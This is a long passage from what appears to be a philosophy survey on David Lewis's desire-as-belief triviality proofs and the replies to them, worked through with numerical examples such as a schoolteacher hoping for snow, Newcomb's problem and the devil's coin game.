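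For the schoolteacher, snow had a desirability of 8 and a dry day 4, so the tautology has a desirability of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8. Jeffrey's convention sets the tautology's desirability to zero, which means subtracting 4.8 from all her desirabilities. Suppose a series of forecasts then raises her credence in snow, while her probability that the school closes if it snows stays at 0.75. If she resets the zero after each forecast, her desirabilities change as follows.

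| Credence in snow | Desirability of snow | Desirability of a dry day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | −3.6 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined |

(The last entry is undefined because she has ruled out every dry world, which leaves nothing to average.)

The numbers fit how people respond to news. In Bradley and Stefánsson's example, you are almost certain that you will survive the day, so hearing that you will isn't exciting, but hearing that you won't would be devastating. They find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they lack. Economists often measure the strength of a desire by what a person would give up to satisfy it, which gives the same result. The teacher might give up something to make it snow tomorrow, but nothing if she could already see it falling.

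The objection also applies to the narrower form of Invariance in Lewis's 1988 paper, because $B$ can be a single world. When the teacher becomes certain that a particular world is actual, that world's desirability also has to equal the tautology's.

### Propositions about their own goodness

Lewis had already argued that an anti-Humean in particular must accept Invariance, because each fully specific world comes with its own hypothesis about what is good. Bradley and Stefánsson concede that if he is right, they have only explained why the thesis conflicts with decision theory and haven't refuted him.

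They accept that there are propositions about goodness, and that the desirability of $A$, given that $A$ is good to degree $i$, should be $i$. But they deny that *every* proposition has a matching goodness proposition. Lewis's fully specific worlds have to settle whether pain is good. If changing your mind about goodness could change how much you value anything that is true in a world, the world must also settle whether it is good that pain is good, and so on. There would then have to be a proposition, which they call MAX, that describes everything in the world and includes the claim that it would be good if MAX were true. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that there are propositions like this.

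MAX may not be as suspicious as it sounds. If propositions are sets of worlds, then MAX is a set with one member, $w$, and "MAX is good" is another set, which either contains $w$ or doesn't. A model with three worlds has only eight propositions, so you could list each one with its goodness proposition and find no regress or paradox. Lewis could also reply that he didn't invent MAX, because his thesis, as stated, applies to every proposition, including the fully specific ones.

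The better version of the complaint is that an anti-Humean doesn't need such a general thesis. She wants to connect desires for snow, jobs and charitable gifts with beliefs about whether those things are good, and she can leave out propositions that are themselves about goodness. But she still faces Williams's simpler derivation of Invariance, which doesn't involve MAX and requires only that the value of each complete world stays the same when she learns something.

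### Fixed values or a moving zero

Jeffrey's theory now seems to imply both Invariance and its denial, and Schwarz explains how in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. Suppose a person considers two worlds equally probable, and their values are +1 and −1, so the tautology has a desirability of 0. She then learns that the second world is actual. If the worlds keep their values, the desirability of the tautology falls to −1, because only the second world is left. If the tautology has to stay at 0, the value of the second world must rise from −1 to 0. She can keep both the values of worlds and the neutrality of the tautology only if what she learned was neutral to begin with.

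Under the two policies, $B$ has different desirabilities after a person learns $A$. If worlds keep their values, the desirability of $B$ becomes $V(A \text{ and } B)$. If she moves the zero point to $A$'s previous desirability, it becomes $V(A \text{ and } B) - V(A)$, which is 0 when $B$ is $A$ itself.

Each policy suits a different everyday measure of value. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each worth $5 to you, and neither affects the value of the other. If you already have $A$, you should pay $5 for $B$, as the subtraction gives, and not $10. If someone asks how happy you would be with both, the answer is $10. Schwarz compares arguing over which policy is correct to arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or in Fahrenheit, and he credits the point to a 1977 paper by Jeffrey. He advises against switching scales mid-argument, and Invariance holds on a single scale.

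James Joyce also thinks that things we know or suppose to be true can still be desirable. In his example, someone is choosing between birding and surfing and doesn't know whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce wants to compare how desirable things are on the supposition that she goes birding with how desirable they are on the supposition that she goes surfing. If the zero point of the desirability scale moves with each supposition, both values are 0 and the comparison is useless.

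Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, replies that someone choosing between birding and surfing can compare the two prospects from her current point of view, without adopting either supposition. In an invented example, birding is worth 10 with binoculars and 4 without, surfing is worth 9 with a wetsuit and 1 without, and her friend is equally likely to bring the binoculars or the wetsuit whatever she chooses. Birding then has an expected value of 7 and surfing 5, so Joyce and Bradley agree that she should go birding. Bradley accepts that both measures of desirability are of interest, but he finds it odd that Joyce factors out the supposition when measuring probability and leaves it in when measuring desirability.

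The dispute about Invariance is mostly about where to put the zero on the desirability scale. In the table of forecasts, the gap between snow and a dry day is 4 in every row where both have a desirability, and someone who never reset the zero would have written 8 and 4 each time. Bradley and Stefánsson use this to reassure ethical objectivists, who might object that the goodness of snow shouldn't depend on how likely snow is. They say the ranking of worlds from better to worse can stay fixed while only the numbers that represent it change, as happens when length or temperature is measured on a different scale.

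This is a good answer about desirability, but the desire-as-belief thesis equates desirability with a credence, which has a fixed zero. If the tautology has a constant desirability $c$ between 0 and 1 on Lewis's scale, then by Bradley and Stefánsson's argument everything the teacher is certain of also has desirability $c$. The thesis then requires her credence that each of these things is good to be $c$. For example, if she is certain that snow is falling, that a friend is out of hospital and that a war has begun, she would have to be equally confident that each is good.

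The winter example also shows that the thesis fails without Invariance. At the moment snow is good news for the teacher, so its desirability is above $c$. If she learns that the school will close, she becomes certain that it will snow, since in her worlds the school closes only when it snows, and the desirability of snow is then exactly $c$. If she learns that the school will open, snow becomes bad news, with a desirability below $c$. Suppose the thesis holds in all three states and Å stays the same. Then her credence in Å is above $c$ today but would be $c$ or lower whichever she learns. But if she conditionalizes, her credence today is a weighted average of the two credences she might end up with, so it can't be higher than both.

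Rejecting Invariance therefore blocks step 3 of the 1996 proof but doesn't rescue the thesis Lewis attacked. Bradley and Stefánsson don't claim that it does. They reject the two-level thesis because of a separate counterexample, and they think goodness propositions must change content as a person learns, which means giving up a fixed Å.

### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List keep Å fixed and keep Invariance, at least in some cases. They divide each possible world into a factual state $f$, which covers all the physical facts, and an evaluative state $e$, which covers all the facts about what is good. Every factual state can occur with every evaluative state. A proposition is purely factual if it rules out only factual states, and purely evaluative if it rules out only evaluative ones.

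Many philosophers believe that the physical facts determine which things are good, which would make most of these combinations impossible. Bradley and List reply that the worlds in a theory of rational belief are the ones a person can't rule out, so someone who doesn't know the correct theory of value may have to consider several evaluative states for the same physical facts.

They then require that the person's credences treat facts and values as independent:

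$$P(f, e) = P_F(f) \times P_E(e).$$

The schoolteacher can illustrate this with new values. Suppose she has credence 0.6 that rest matters more than lessons and 0.4 that lessons matter more. If rest matters more, only a day with the school closed is good, and if lessons matter more, only a day with the school open is good. She values good worlds at 1 and the others at 0.

| Factual state | Rest matters more | Lessons matter more | Total |
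|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, school closed | 0.09 (good) | 0.06 (not good) | 0.15 |
| Snow, school open | 0.03 (not good) | 0.02 (good) | 0.05 |
| Dry, school open | 0.48 (not good) | 0.32 (good) | 0.80 |

The desirability of the first factual state is 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.6. The proposition that this state would be good is the proposition that rest matters more, and her credence in that is also 0.6. For each of the other two states, the desirability and the credence are both 0.4, so the thesis holds for every row.

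The thesis still holds when she learns a fact. If she finds out that the school will open, the first row disappears and the probabilities in the other rows grow in proportion. Her credences about rest and lessons stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the desirability of each remaining row does not change. The thesis also holds if she learns something purely evaluative. If she becomes certain that rest matters more, the second column disappears, and the desirability of the first row and her credence that it is good both rise to 1.

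The evidence in Lewis's proof is of neither kind. It is "$A$ or Å", where $A$ is the first row and Å the first column. Learning it removes the two lower cells of the second column and leaves the other four. Her credence that rest matters more rises to 0.60 / 0.66, or about 0.91, while the desirability of the first row remains 0.6. Credences keep the product form if the evidence rules out whole rows, whole columns or both, but "$A$ or Å" rules out only parts of rows and columns. Bradley and List say that such propositions have both factual and evaluative implications, so it is natural that learning one should connect a person's factual and evaluative opinions.

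The construction avoids Lewis's contradiction, but ordinary propositions such as snow still pose a problem. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of snow is (0.09 + 0.02) / 0.20 = 0.55. If the teacher learns that the school will open, the desirability of snow falls to 0.4. But learning a fact never changes her credence in a purely evaluative proposition, so her credence in such a proposition can't always equal the desirability of snow. Bradley and List avoid a formal conflict by defining the desirability of a factual proposition as the credence that it is good, but then desirability no longer has to be Jeffrey's average.

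They seem to see the difficulty. In a note they say that the "least objectionable version" of the thesis covers only maximally specific factual propositions, the single rows of the table. For other propositions, desirability and credence in goodness may differ. That version is consistent with Jeffrey's formula, but it doesn't cover much of what people want, because people don't desire a complete physical history of the universe under that description. Williams makes a similar complaint about another proposal limited to complete outcomes, since an anti-Humean wants to say that believing it good to give this money to charity can itself move you to give.

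Independence is also a demanding requirement. What a trusted friend says about rest is a physical fact, and so is how the teacher feels after a week without sleep. If her credences have the product form, learning either fact cannot change her opinion about whether rest matters more than lessons. But most people change their minds about what is good because of things they hear and feel.

Bradley and List accept that facts and values are sometimes correlated in a person's credences. They conclude that three claims can't all be true: that the desire for $A$ always equals the belief that $A$ is good, that learning $A$ never changes the desire for it (Invariance), and that the truth of $A$ is sometimes evidence about whether $A$ is good. Humeans reject the first claim, and someone who adopts the product construction rejects the third. An anti-Humean who thinks that facts can be evidence about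 values should reject Invariance.

Bradley and List support that last option with an example about the decathlon. The factual states are an athlete's times and distances, and the evaluative states are standards that determine from those results how good an athlete she is. An athlete who expects to do well in the high jump and badly in the 100 metres will hope for a standard that favours high-jumpers. If she learns that she will do well in the 100 metres, she may hope for the opposite. They take this to show that her evaluations of worlds depend on her beliefs.

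Lewis could describe the example without that conclusion, by giving a value of 1 to each world where the standard favours her better event and 0 to the others. If she has a credence of 0.9 that she is better at the high jump, and treats the standard as independent of her results, then a standard that favours high-jumpers has a desirability of 0.9. After she learns that sprinting is her better event, its desirability is 0. The value of each complete world does not change. Her desires about standards change because she learns a fact about herself, just as the teacher's desire for snow changed when she learned that the school would open.

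### What a person can learn

Williams accepts the derivation of Invariance but doubts that every proposition could be someone's total evidence. His doubt covers plain facts as well as "$A$ or Å". He says it isn't obvious that we can get purely factual information without changing our views about what is good. If rationality requires beliefs about goodness to match desires, then perhaps a rational person who learns a fact adjusts those beliefs at the same time, and the fact alone is never her total evidence.

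How much evidence would this reply have to exclude? Suppose a person is about to learn which of the answers $E_1, \dots, E_n$ is true. Suppose also that worlds keep their values, that Å is fixed, that $A$ is possible under every answer, and that the thesis will hold after each one. As in the 1988 proof, her credence in Å and the desirability of $A$ today are averages of their later values, but the weights are $P(E_i)$ for the first and $P(E_i \mid A)$ for the second. Subtracting the first average from the second gives

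$$V(A) - P(\text{Å}) = \sum_i \bigl[P(E_i \mid A) - P(E_i)\bigr]\, V(A \text{ and } E_i).$$

The thesis holds today only if the right-hand side is zero. For the teacher in the original example, with values divided by ten, that side is (0.75 − 0.15) × 1 + (0.25 − 0.85) × 0.2 = 0.48, which is the gap between 0.80 and 0.32 in Lewis's 1988 argument.

The formula doesn't require the answers to be purely factual. If the teacher's total evidence when she hears about the school also includes something about what is good, the answers are longer, but they still divide up the possibilities and the same formula applies. To save the thesis, the right-hand side would have to be zero for every set of answers anyone could get. That would rule out much ordinary evidence, since evidence that makes something more likely often also makes it more or less desirable.

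Williams might prefer to say that learning a fact isn't always a matter of conditionalizing on one of a list of answers. He thinks the best response to Lewis is a more sophisticated account of updating, which he says he develops elsewhere. Such an account would have an odd consequence for the teacher. If the thesis holds now and after each answer, her credence that snow would be good is 0.80 today, and will be 1 if she learns that the school is closing and 0.2 if she learns that it is opening. Her expected credence after the answer is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32. So she is fairly confident that snow would be good but expects to become much less confident when she learns about the school, even though she has no reason to distrust what she will learn.

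Williams also mentions Andrew McGonigal's suggestion that perhaps nobody has the full concept of goodness unless her judgements about goodness motivate her in the way the thesis describes. Conditionalization could then take a rational person to a state where the thesis fails. She would still be perfectly rational, but she would now use "good" for a thinner concept, so the thesis would remain true of everyone who has the full concept. But people would then lose the full concept too easily, since the teacher could lose it just by ringing the school.

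Another defense of the thesis is that Lewis's standard is too strict, because one of his own principles fails it. Roughly, his Principal Principle is that your credence in an event should equal its objective chance if you know that chance. *Jeffrey conditionalization, the principal principle, the desire as belief thesis* (2013) shows that Jeffrey's extended rule for uncertain evidence doesn't preserve this principle, and argues that Lewis's reason for rejecting the desire-as-belief thesis therefore also counts against the principle.

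A coin toss makes the claim plausible. You know that a coin is fair, you glimpse it in bad light after it lands, and your credence in heads rises to 0.8. You still know that the chance of heads on that toss was 0.5, so your credence no longer matches the known chance, yet you have done nothing irrational. Lewis could reply that he made an exception for such evidence, which tells you about the outcome other than by telling you about its chance. An anti-Humean could ask for an exception too, but hers would have to be much wider, because the thesis fails even when the teacher learns something as ordinary as whether a school is open.

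### Campbell's argument

Campbell accepts Invariance and doesn't restrict what people can learn. He argues that Lewis contradicts the thesis while trying to refute it. His argument begins with the proposition $H$ that a good state of affairs obtains.

1. It is trivially true that $H$ would be good, and trivially false that not-$H$ would be good. A rational person gives these two claims credences of 1 and 0.
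2. By the desire-as-belief thesis, $V(H) = 1$ and $V(\text{not-}H) = 0$.
3. By Jeffrey's averaging formula, the desirability of the tautology is $P(H) \times 1 + P(\text{not-}H) \times 0$, which is $P(H)$.
4. The same formula applied to $A$ and not-$A$ gives $P(H) = P(A)\,V(A) + P(\text{not-}A)\,V(\text{not-}A)$.
5. Now let the person learn $A$. The left side becomes $P(H \mid A)$. On the right only $V(A)$ is left, and by Invariance it has not changed. So $V(A) = P(H \mid A)$.
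6. By the thesis again, $P(\text{Å}) = P(H \mid A)$.

In the last line, her credence that $A$ is good equals her credence in a good outcome given $A$. Campbell concludes that $P(\text{Å})$ is really a conditional credence. Conditionalizing on $A$ twice has the same effect as doing it once, so learning $A$ can't change her credence in Å, which guarantees the independence that Lewis derives in step 4 of his proof. Lewis then draws a diagram in which $A$ and Å are two overlapping regions, and shows that learning "$A$ or Å" destroys the independence. Campbell objects that the diagram assumes the thesis is false. If the thesis were true, Å would not be a separate region, and her credence in Å would be the fraction of the $A$ region that lies inside $H$.

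Campbell's derivation works if the proposition $H$ means that things are good as a whole. $H$ has to mean this because step 2 gives it the highest possible desirability, which by Jeffrey's formula requires every world in $H$ with positive probability to have a value of 1. If $H$ meant only that at least one good thing is true, it would hold in almost every world, including dreadful ones where someone finds a coin in the street.

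The charge that Lewis begs the question is harder to accept. The thesis says that Å is a proposition, which is a set of worlds, so Å can be drawn as a region in a diagram. Lewis's only other assumption about the diagram is that all four combinations of $A$ and Å have positive probability. Learning "$A$ or Å" then raises the credence in Å but leaves $P(H \mid A)$ unchanged, because it rules out no world where $A$ is true. If, as Campbell shows, the thesis implies that these two quantities are always equal, then it conflicts with conditionalization. Lewis set out to prove this conflict, and deriving a contradiction from an opponent's thesis together with other premises doesn't beg the question.

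Sometimes no suitable Å exists even before anyone learns anything. The teacher's three worlds have credences of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. If only the first is good, her credence in a good outcome given snow is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, but no set of these worlds has a probability of 0.75. Dividing the worlds more finely, for instance by the result of a coin toss, can supply a set with the right probability today, but some things she could learn would make that set's probability differ from $P(H \mid A)$.

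Campbell knows that Lewis's work on conditionals threatens his result in this way. He says in a note that he thinks Lewis's 1976 proof is mistaken and that he will argue for this elsewhere. One could develop his position by treating Å as the conditional "if $A$, then $H$" and using a richer notion of proposition, such as Bradley's, in which a proposition is a set of sequences of worlds. Each sequence specifies what is actually the case and what is or would be the case under various suppositions. Bradley derives from this theory the principle that a rational person's credence in a conditional equals the corresponding conditional credence, which is what Campbell needs. But the same arithmetic applies to sets of sequences as to sets of worlds, so learning "$A$ or Å" would still raise the credence in Å without changing $P(H \mid A)$. Campbell would have to add that nobody can learn this disjunction,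 and his reply would then depend on the kind of restriction Williams proposes.

The equation in step 5, $V(A) = P(H \mid A)$, doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't contain Å. Campbell says that Lewis regarded an equation of the same form as unproblematic, but took it to express a very strong anti-Humean view on which all rational people aim at the same good. Campbell replies that in his own equation, $H$ can differ from person to person, so two people with the same beliefs can still want different things.

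## Replies that redefine goodness or desirability

Campbell lets the good that people aim at differ from one person to another. Hájek and Pettit go further and let the proposition that $A$ is good change for one person as her credences and values change. They accept Lewis's algebra but reject his assumption that Å is fixed. Byrne and Hájek instead redefine desirability, measuring the desirability of $A$ by what would happen if $A$ were true rather than by how welcome the news of $A$ would be.

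### Reversing the quantifiers

Write $\langle P, V\rangle$ for a person's credences and desirabilities at a given time. Lewis's thesis is then

$$\forall A\;\; \exists\, \text{Å}\;\; \forall \langle P, V\rangle \;\; V(A) = P(\text{Å}),$$

which says that each proposition has one goodness proposition that works for every rational state of mind. Hájek and Pettit put the state of mind first:

$$\forall \langle P, V\rangle\;\; \forall A\;\; \exists\, \text{Å} \;\; V(A) = P(\text{Å}).$$

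Now each state of mind can have its own Å. They call this thesis Indexical Desire-as-Belief. (Indexical words are ones like "I" and "now", which stand for different things depending on who uses them and when.)

In the hiring example, learning "$A$ or Å" raised your credence in Å from 1/2 to 2/3 and left the desirability of hiring Meane at 1/2. Hájek and Pettit would say that 2/3 is your credence in the proposition that *used to be* Å. In your new state, "hiring Meane would be good" may express a different proposition, in which your credence is 1/2. The 1988 proof fails for the same reason. If Å can be a different proposition at each point, the credence in Å no longer has to follow a straight line.

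Lewis anticipated this reply in 1996 and thought that it matched desirabilities with credences too easily, writing that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". Hájek and Pettit answer with Lewis's remark in his 1988 paper that "a trivial truth is still a truth".

They also doubt that it is so easy to find an Å whose credence matches the desirability. If a person's credences take only finitely many values, a desirability may fall between them. After you hear "yes" in the hiring example, three combinations remain with a credence of 1/3 each, so every proposition built from them has a credence of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. None of these matches the desirability of 1/2, and you would need to divide the worlds more finely to find an Å with a credence of 1/2.

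Their main answer is that Lewis has changed the question. He objects that we would have no reason to call such an Å the proposition that $A$ is *objectively* good. But the debate began with whether beliefs and desires are necessarily connected, which isn't a question about objective goodness. An anti-Humean could have a substantive theory of which proposition Å is in each state of mind, even if it isn't the same proposition for everyone.

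This reply is fair if its defender has a theory that specifies Å before anyone compares the numbers. Such a theory could turn out to be wrong, so a match would not be trivial.

### Relative meanings of "good" and "right"

Hájek and Pettit find views in existing moral philosophy on which a change in someone's attitudes can change what she means by "good". The simplest is the subjectivism that G. E. Moore discussed in the early twentieth century, on which "it is good that $A$" means "I approve of $A$", so John and Mary each use the sentence to describe their own attitudes. James Dreier's speaker-relativism is similar, but takes the sentence to mean "$A$ accords with the relevant standards", which may simply be the speaker's own.

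Hájek and Pettit think expressivists are arguably committed to something close to this. Expressivists say that calling a thing good expresses approval rather than reporting it. But speakers call a thing good when they believe they approve of it, so it's hard to separate expressing approval from reporting it.

"Right" is a more promising case, because many philosophers who think goodness is objective still let rightness depend on what the agent believes. Suppose you are driving a sick neighbour to hospital. The short road takes 20 minutes if it is open and 80 if you have to turn back, and the long road always takes 40. If your credence that the short road is open is 0.9, its expected time is 26 minutes and you should take it. If news of a storm lowers your credence to 0.5, its expected time rises to 50 minutes and you should take the long road. What counts as good, getting there quickly, hasn't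 changed. But "the short road is right for me" means that the short road is best in expectation *by my credences*, so it expresses a different proposition after the news.

This reading of "right" is a form of consequentialism, on which the right act is the one with the best expected results. Hájek and Pettit note that consequentialists can make rightness relative to the agent's credences or to her view of what is good. They find the first more plausible, since most consequentialists think people can be mistaken about what is good.

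Non-consequentialists can use the agent's credences too. Some hold that a person must avoid violence even if a violent act would prevent more violence. But people can rarely be certain that an act will harm nobody, so these non-consequentialists also need to address expected harm. Hájek and Pettit compare this use of credences with how the word "rational" works. In Bayesian theory, an act is rational for someone if it maximizes expected utility according to her own credences and utilities, and nobody finds it strange that this depends on her state of mind.

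It's less clear that these meanings give the equation $V(A) = P(\text{Å})$. If you know your own credences, you can work out that the short road is right for you, so your credence that it is right is 1. But its desirability need not be near the top of the scale, since you would much prefer that your neighbour weren't ill. Subjectivism has the same problem. Someone who knows that she mildly approves of a plan is certain that she approves of it. Her credence would match the plan's desirability only if she were unsure, to exactly the right degree, whether she approved of it.

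The version with levels of goodness does better. Let "$A$ is good to degree $i$" mean "the desirability of $A$ for me is $i$". A person who knows her own desires gives credence 1 to the correct level, so the expected level equals $V(A)$ whatever she learns. But this reduces the thesis to the claim that she desires $A$ as much as she thinks she does, and Lewis's complaint about an easy victory seems right.

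Even a version of desire-as-belief that relativizes goodness to a state of mind can fail if the agent doesn't know her own desires. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, agree that this relativization blocks the triviality results, but they describe someone looking at a painting that is either a real Rembrandt, worth 15 to her, or an excellent forgery, worth 5. She would recognize a real Rembrandt, but if the painting is a forgery, she can't tell and gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. In that case, the desirability of having this painting in front of her is (15 + 5) / 2 = 10. If she learned that this was its desirability for her, she could infer that the painting was a forgery, because otherwise the figure would have been 15. Its desirability would then fall to 5.

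The equation also fails before she learns anything. She thinks her desirability is equally likely to be 15 (if the painting is real) or 10 (if it isn't), so she expects it to be 12.5, but it is actually 10.

Russell and Hawthorne add that relativized principles are less plausible to begin with. It sounds right that someone who learns that $A$ is good should desire $A$, but it is not obvious that someone who learns how much she desired $A$ a moment ago should desire it that much now.

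### Disagreement about what is good

If "good" means "approved of by me", someone who says that charity is good and someone who says that it isn't don't contradict each other, because each is reporting their own attitude and both reports may be true. Lewis raised this objection in the parallel debate about conditionals. Bas van Fraassen had suggested that "if $A$, then $B$" expresses a proposition that depends on the speaker's credences, which would avoid Lewis's proofs. Lewis asked how people could then disagree about a conditional or change their minds about one. Hájek and Pettit say that this exchange was an important source for their idea.

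They reply that people can have a reason to argue even if they don't contradict each other. Suppose we all assume our minds work the same way, so that if you and I have different attitudes, at least one of us has made a mistake or lacks some information. Your saying "that isn't good" then gives me a reason to check my own attitude.

The reply works well for "right". If you say that the short road is right and your passenger says that it isn't, you might both be correct about your own credences. But you still have good reason to ask her why she disagrees, because you both want to reach the hospital quickly and she may have heard that the storm brought down a tree.

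"Good" is harder, because people who agree on all the facts may still approve of different things. The assumption that our minds work alike has to mean here that we would approve of the same things if nothing had gone wrong. If that is true, "good" could mean "what all of us would approve of if nothing had gone wrong". This would let people contradict each other again, and it seems closer to what they are arguing about. But it would also give everyone the same Å, so Lewis's proofs would apply to it. Hájek and Pettit claim only that anti-Humeans can take refuge in an established view.

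They also allow that Hume might not have minded a necessary connection between my desires and my beliefs about my own attitudes. They think he wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on desire, and Lewis's results support him on that. Accepting the connection would concede much less than giving up that separation.

### Learning and supposing

Williams uses Kennedy's assassination to distinguish learning a proposition from supposing it counterfactually. Someone who learns that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy should conclude that somebody else did. But *if* Oswald hadn't shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. Learning $A$ changes your beliefs about how things actually are. Supposing $A$ counterfactually means asking what would have followed from $A$, while keeping your beliefs about whatever doesn't depend on it.

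Jeffrey's $V$ uses the probabilities you should have after learning $A$. Causal decision theory uses the probabilities you have when you suppose $A$ counterfactually. Write $P^A$ for these. The causal desirability of $A$ is

$$U(A) = \sum_w P^A(w)\, u(w).$$

The standard example in which $U$ and $V$ disagree is Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. You may take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. Someone who is good at predicting such choices has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted you would take both.

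Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever you choose, and you think you are equally likely to choose either. Taking one box has a news value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both has a news value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. But your choice can't affect what is already in the opaque box. Your credence that the million is there is 0.5, so the causal desirabilities are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both.

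Lewis thought that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but that taking one is more desirable. Williams finds some support for this in what you would hope afterwards. If you woke the next day having forgotten which you chose, and you cared only about money, you would hope you had taken one box. Byrne and Hájek object to separating what is desirable from what is worth choosing. Williams agrees that the separation is odd, since you could want $A$, all things considered, and be entirely able to make it true, yet rationally make it false.

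If desirability is $U$, the 1996 proof fails at step 3, Invariance. Suppose you learn that you took one box:

| | Before you learn it | After you learn it |
|---|---|---|
| News value of taking one box | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Causal desirability of taking one box | $500,000 | $900,000 |

Your credence that the million is there has gone from 0.5 to 0.9, so the causal desirability of taking one box rises. Its news value stays the same, as Invariance requires. A defender of the causal thesis can therefore let your credence that taking one box is good rise too, and Lewis can't derive the independence of $A$ and Å.

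A variant of the winter example shows how the thesis can hold for causal desirability with a fixed Å. Suppose the head teacher has already decided whether to close the school if it snows. The schoolteacher doesn't know the decision, but she knows it has nothing to do with tomorrow's weather.

| | Would close if it snowed | Would stay open if it snowed |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Dry | 0.60 | 0.20 |

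Let a snowy day with the school closed have a value of 1 and every other day a value of 0, and let Å be the proposition that the school would close if it snowed. The agent's credence in Å is 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.75, which equals the causal desirability of snow.

Suppose she learns that the school will be open, which removes the top left cell. The news value of snow falls to 0, because the school would be open even on a snowy day. But she can still think that if it did snow, the school would probably close. Her credence in Å and the causal desirability of snow both fall only slightly, to 0.60 / 0.85, or about 0.71. If she instead learns "snow or Å", the bottom right cell is removed and both rise to about 0.94, while the news value of snow stays at 0.75. In both cases the causal equation still holds and Lewis's equation fails.

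### Chance brings the problem back

Williams argues that this escape doesn't last. He replaces the failed step with a different change of credences:

1. By the causal thesis, $U(A) = P(\text{Å})$.
2. Consider someone whose credences *are* $P^A$. Supposing $A$ twice has the same effect as supposing it once, so the causal desirability of $A$ is the same for her.
3. The thesis is meant to hold for every coherent person, so it holds for her as well, and her causal desirability for $A$ is $P^A(\text{Å})$.
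4. Therefore $P^A(\text{Å}) = P(\text{Å})$.

The last line is a causal counterpart of Lewis's independence result. Williams needs a formula for $P^A$ to derive a contradiction from it, and he takes two from the literature.

The first uses objective chances. Your credence in $X$ on the supposition that $A$ were true should be your expectation of the chance of $X$ given $A$:

$$P^A(X) = \sum_x x \cdot P\bigl(\mathrm{Ch}(X \mid A) = x\bigr).$$

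For someone who knows all the chances, step 4 then implies that the chance of Å given $A$ equals the chance of Å. Suppose that the chances that result from conditionalizing on "$A$ or Å" are possible chances too. As in Lewis's proof, conditionalizing raises the chance of Å but doesn't change the chance of Å given $A$, so someone who knew the new chances would violate step 4.

The second formula uses causal dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis $K$ is a complete account of how outcomes depend on what the agent does, and

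$$P^A(X) = \sum_K P(K)\, P(X \mid A \text{ and } K).$$

If someone is certain which hypothesis is true, the sum has only one term, and $P^A(X)$ equals $P(X \mid A)$. Causal desirability then equals news value for her, and Lewis's original proof applies.

Both arguments depend on some chance in the world. In the table above, anyone who knows the head teacher's decision is certain either that Å is true or that it is false, so learning "snow or Å" can't change her credence in Å. Suppose instead that the head teacher will toss a fair coin if it snows and close the school on heads. The chance of snow is also 1/2, and the teacher gives each of the four combinations of snow and Å a credence of 1/4. If she learns "snow or Å", her credence in Å rises to 2/3. She still knows that the chance of closure given snow is 1/2, so the causal desirability of snow stays at 1/2 on both of Williams's formulas.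 A defender could say that nobody learns such a thing about a coin that may never be tossed, but this would be another restriction on evidence. It also wouldn't answer the argument from chances, unless the defender denied that those chances are possible.

### Imaging and the devil's game

One version of causal decision theory, defended by James Joyce, does escape triviality. It uses imaging, a way of revising beliefs that *Supposition and Choice* presents as a rival to conditionalization. Imaging on $A$ moves the probability of each world where $A$ is false to the most similar world where $A$ is true. On Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, "if $A$ were true, $B$ would be" is true at a world if $B$ is true at the most similar $A$-world. So $P^A(B)$, the probability of $B$ after imaging on $A$, is the credence that $B$ would be true if $A$ were.

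Now let $G$ be the proposition that things turn out well, and let Å be "if $A$ were true, $G$ would be". In Stalnaker's logic, "if $A$ were true, then if $A$ were true, $G$ would be" is equivalent to Å. Step 4 is then true for every credence function, and no contradiction follows. In the coin example, the causal desirability of snow, calculated by imaging, is the teacher's credence that the school would close if it snowed. This is also her credence in Å, so both rise to 2/3.

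Williams thinks imaging is too flawed to adopt, because it can ignore a risk that the agent knows about. On some theories of counterfactuals, including Lewis's and one that Williams has defended, it is true of an untossed fair coin that if we tossed it a billion times, it wouldn't land heads every time. Suppose the devil offers you a game. If you decline, you get one Smartie. If you play, he tosses a coin very many times, and you get two Smarties unless every toss lands heads, in which case you go to hell. Hell is so bad that even this tiny chance of it outweighs an extra Smartie. But if you are certain that the coin wouldn't land heads every time, imaging gives hell no weight and recommends that you play. Williams also cites cases from John Hawthorne in which someone can be certain that an outcome would occur although its chance is only 1/3.

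The objection depends on a theory of counterfactuals that not everyone accepts. Hájek (2025) argues that we should explain counterfactuals by conditional chances instead of similarity between worlds. This would give hell its proper weight, but it is unlikely to help the desire-as-belief thesis. Williams argues that requiring credences in counterfactuals to match expected conditional chances leads to its own triviality result. That argument is disputed. In *Counterfactual Triviality and Structural Causal Models*, Wu (2022) claims that a version Williams published in 2012 is invalid because two of its four premises concern different types of counterfactual.

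Some philosophers also defend imaging for reasons unrelated to the thesis. Listwa (2018) argues in *The faulty signal problem* that a genuinely causal decision theory needs imaging, because someone deliberating about an act should suppose that she performs it and not treat it as evidence. If that is right, an anti-Humean can accept imaging on the same grounds, but she still needs a theory of counterfactuals that doesn't imply that she should play the devil's game.

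## Desire as expected goodness

The replies so far are all attempts to keep a proposition Å whose credence matches the desirability of $A$. Broome (1991) argues in *Desire, belief and expectation* that neither Humeans nor anti-Humeans need such a proposition. He thinks both should instead say that a rational person desires a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness.

### Broome's equation

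Sort the possible worlds by how good they are, and let $G_i$ be the proposition that the world is good to degree $i$. Broome's desire-as-expectation thesis is then

$$V(A) = \sum_i i\,P(G_i \mid A).$$

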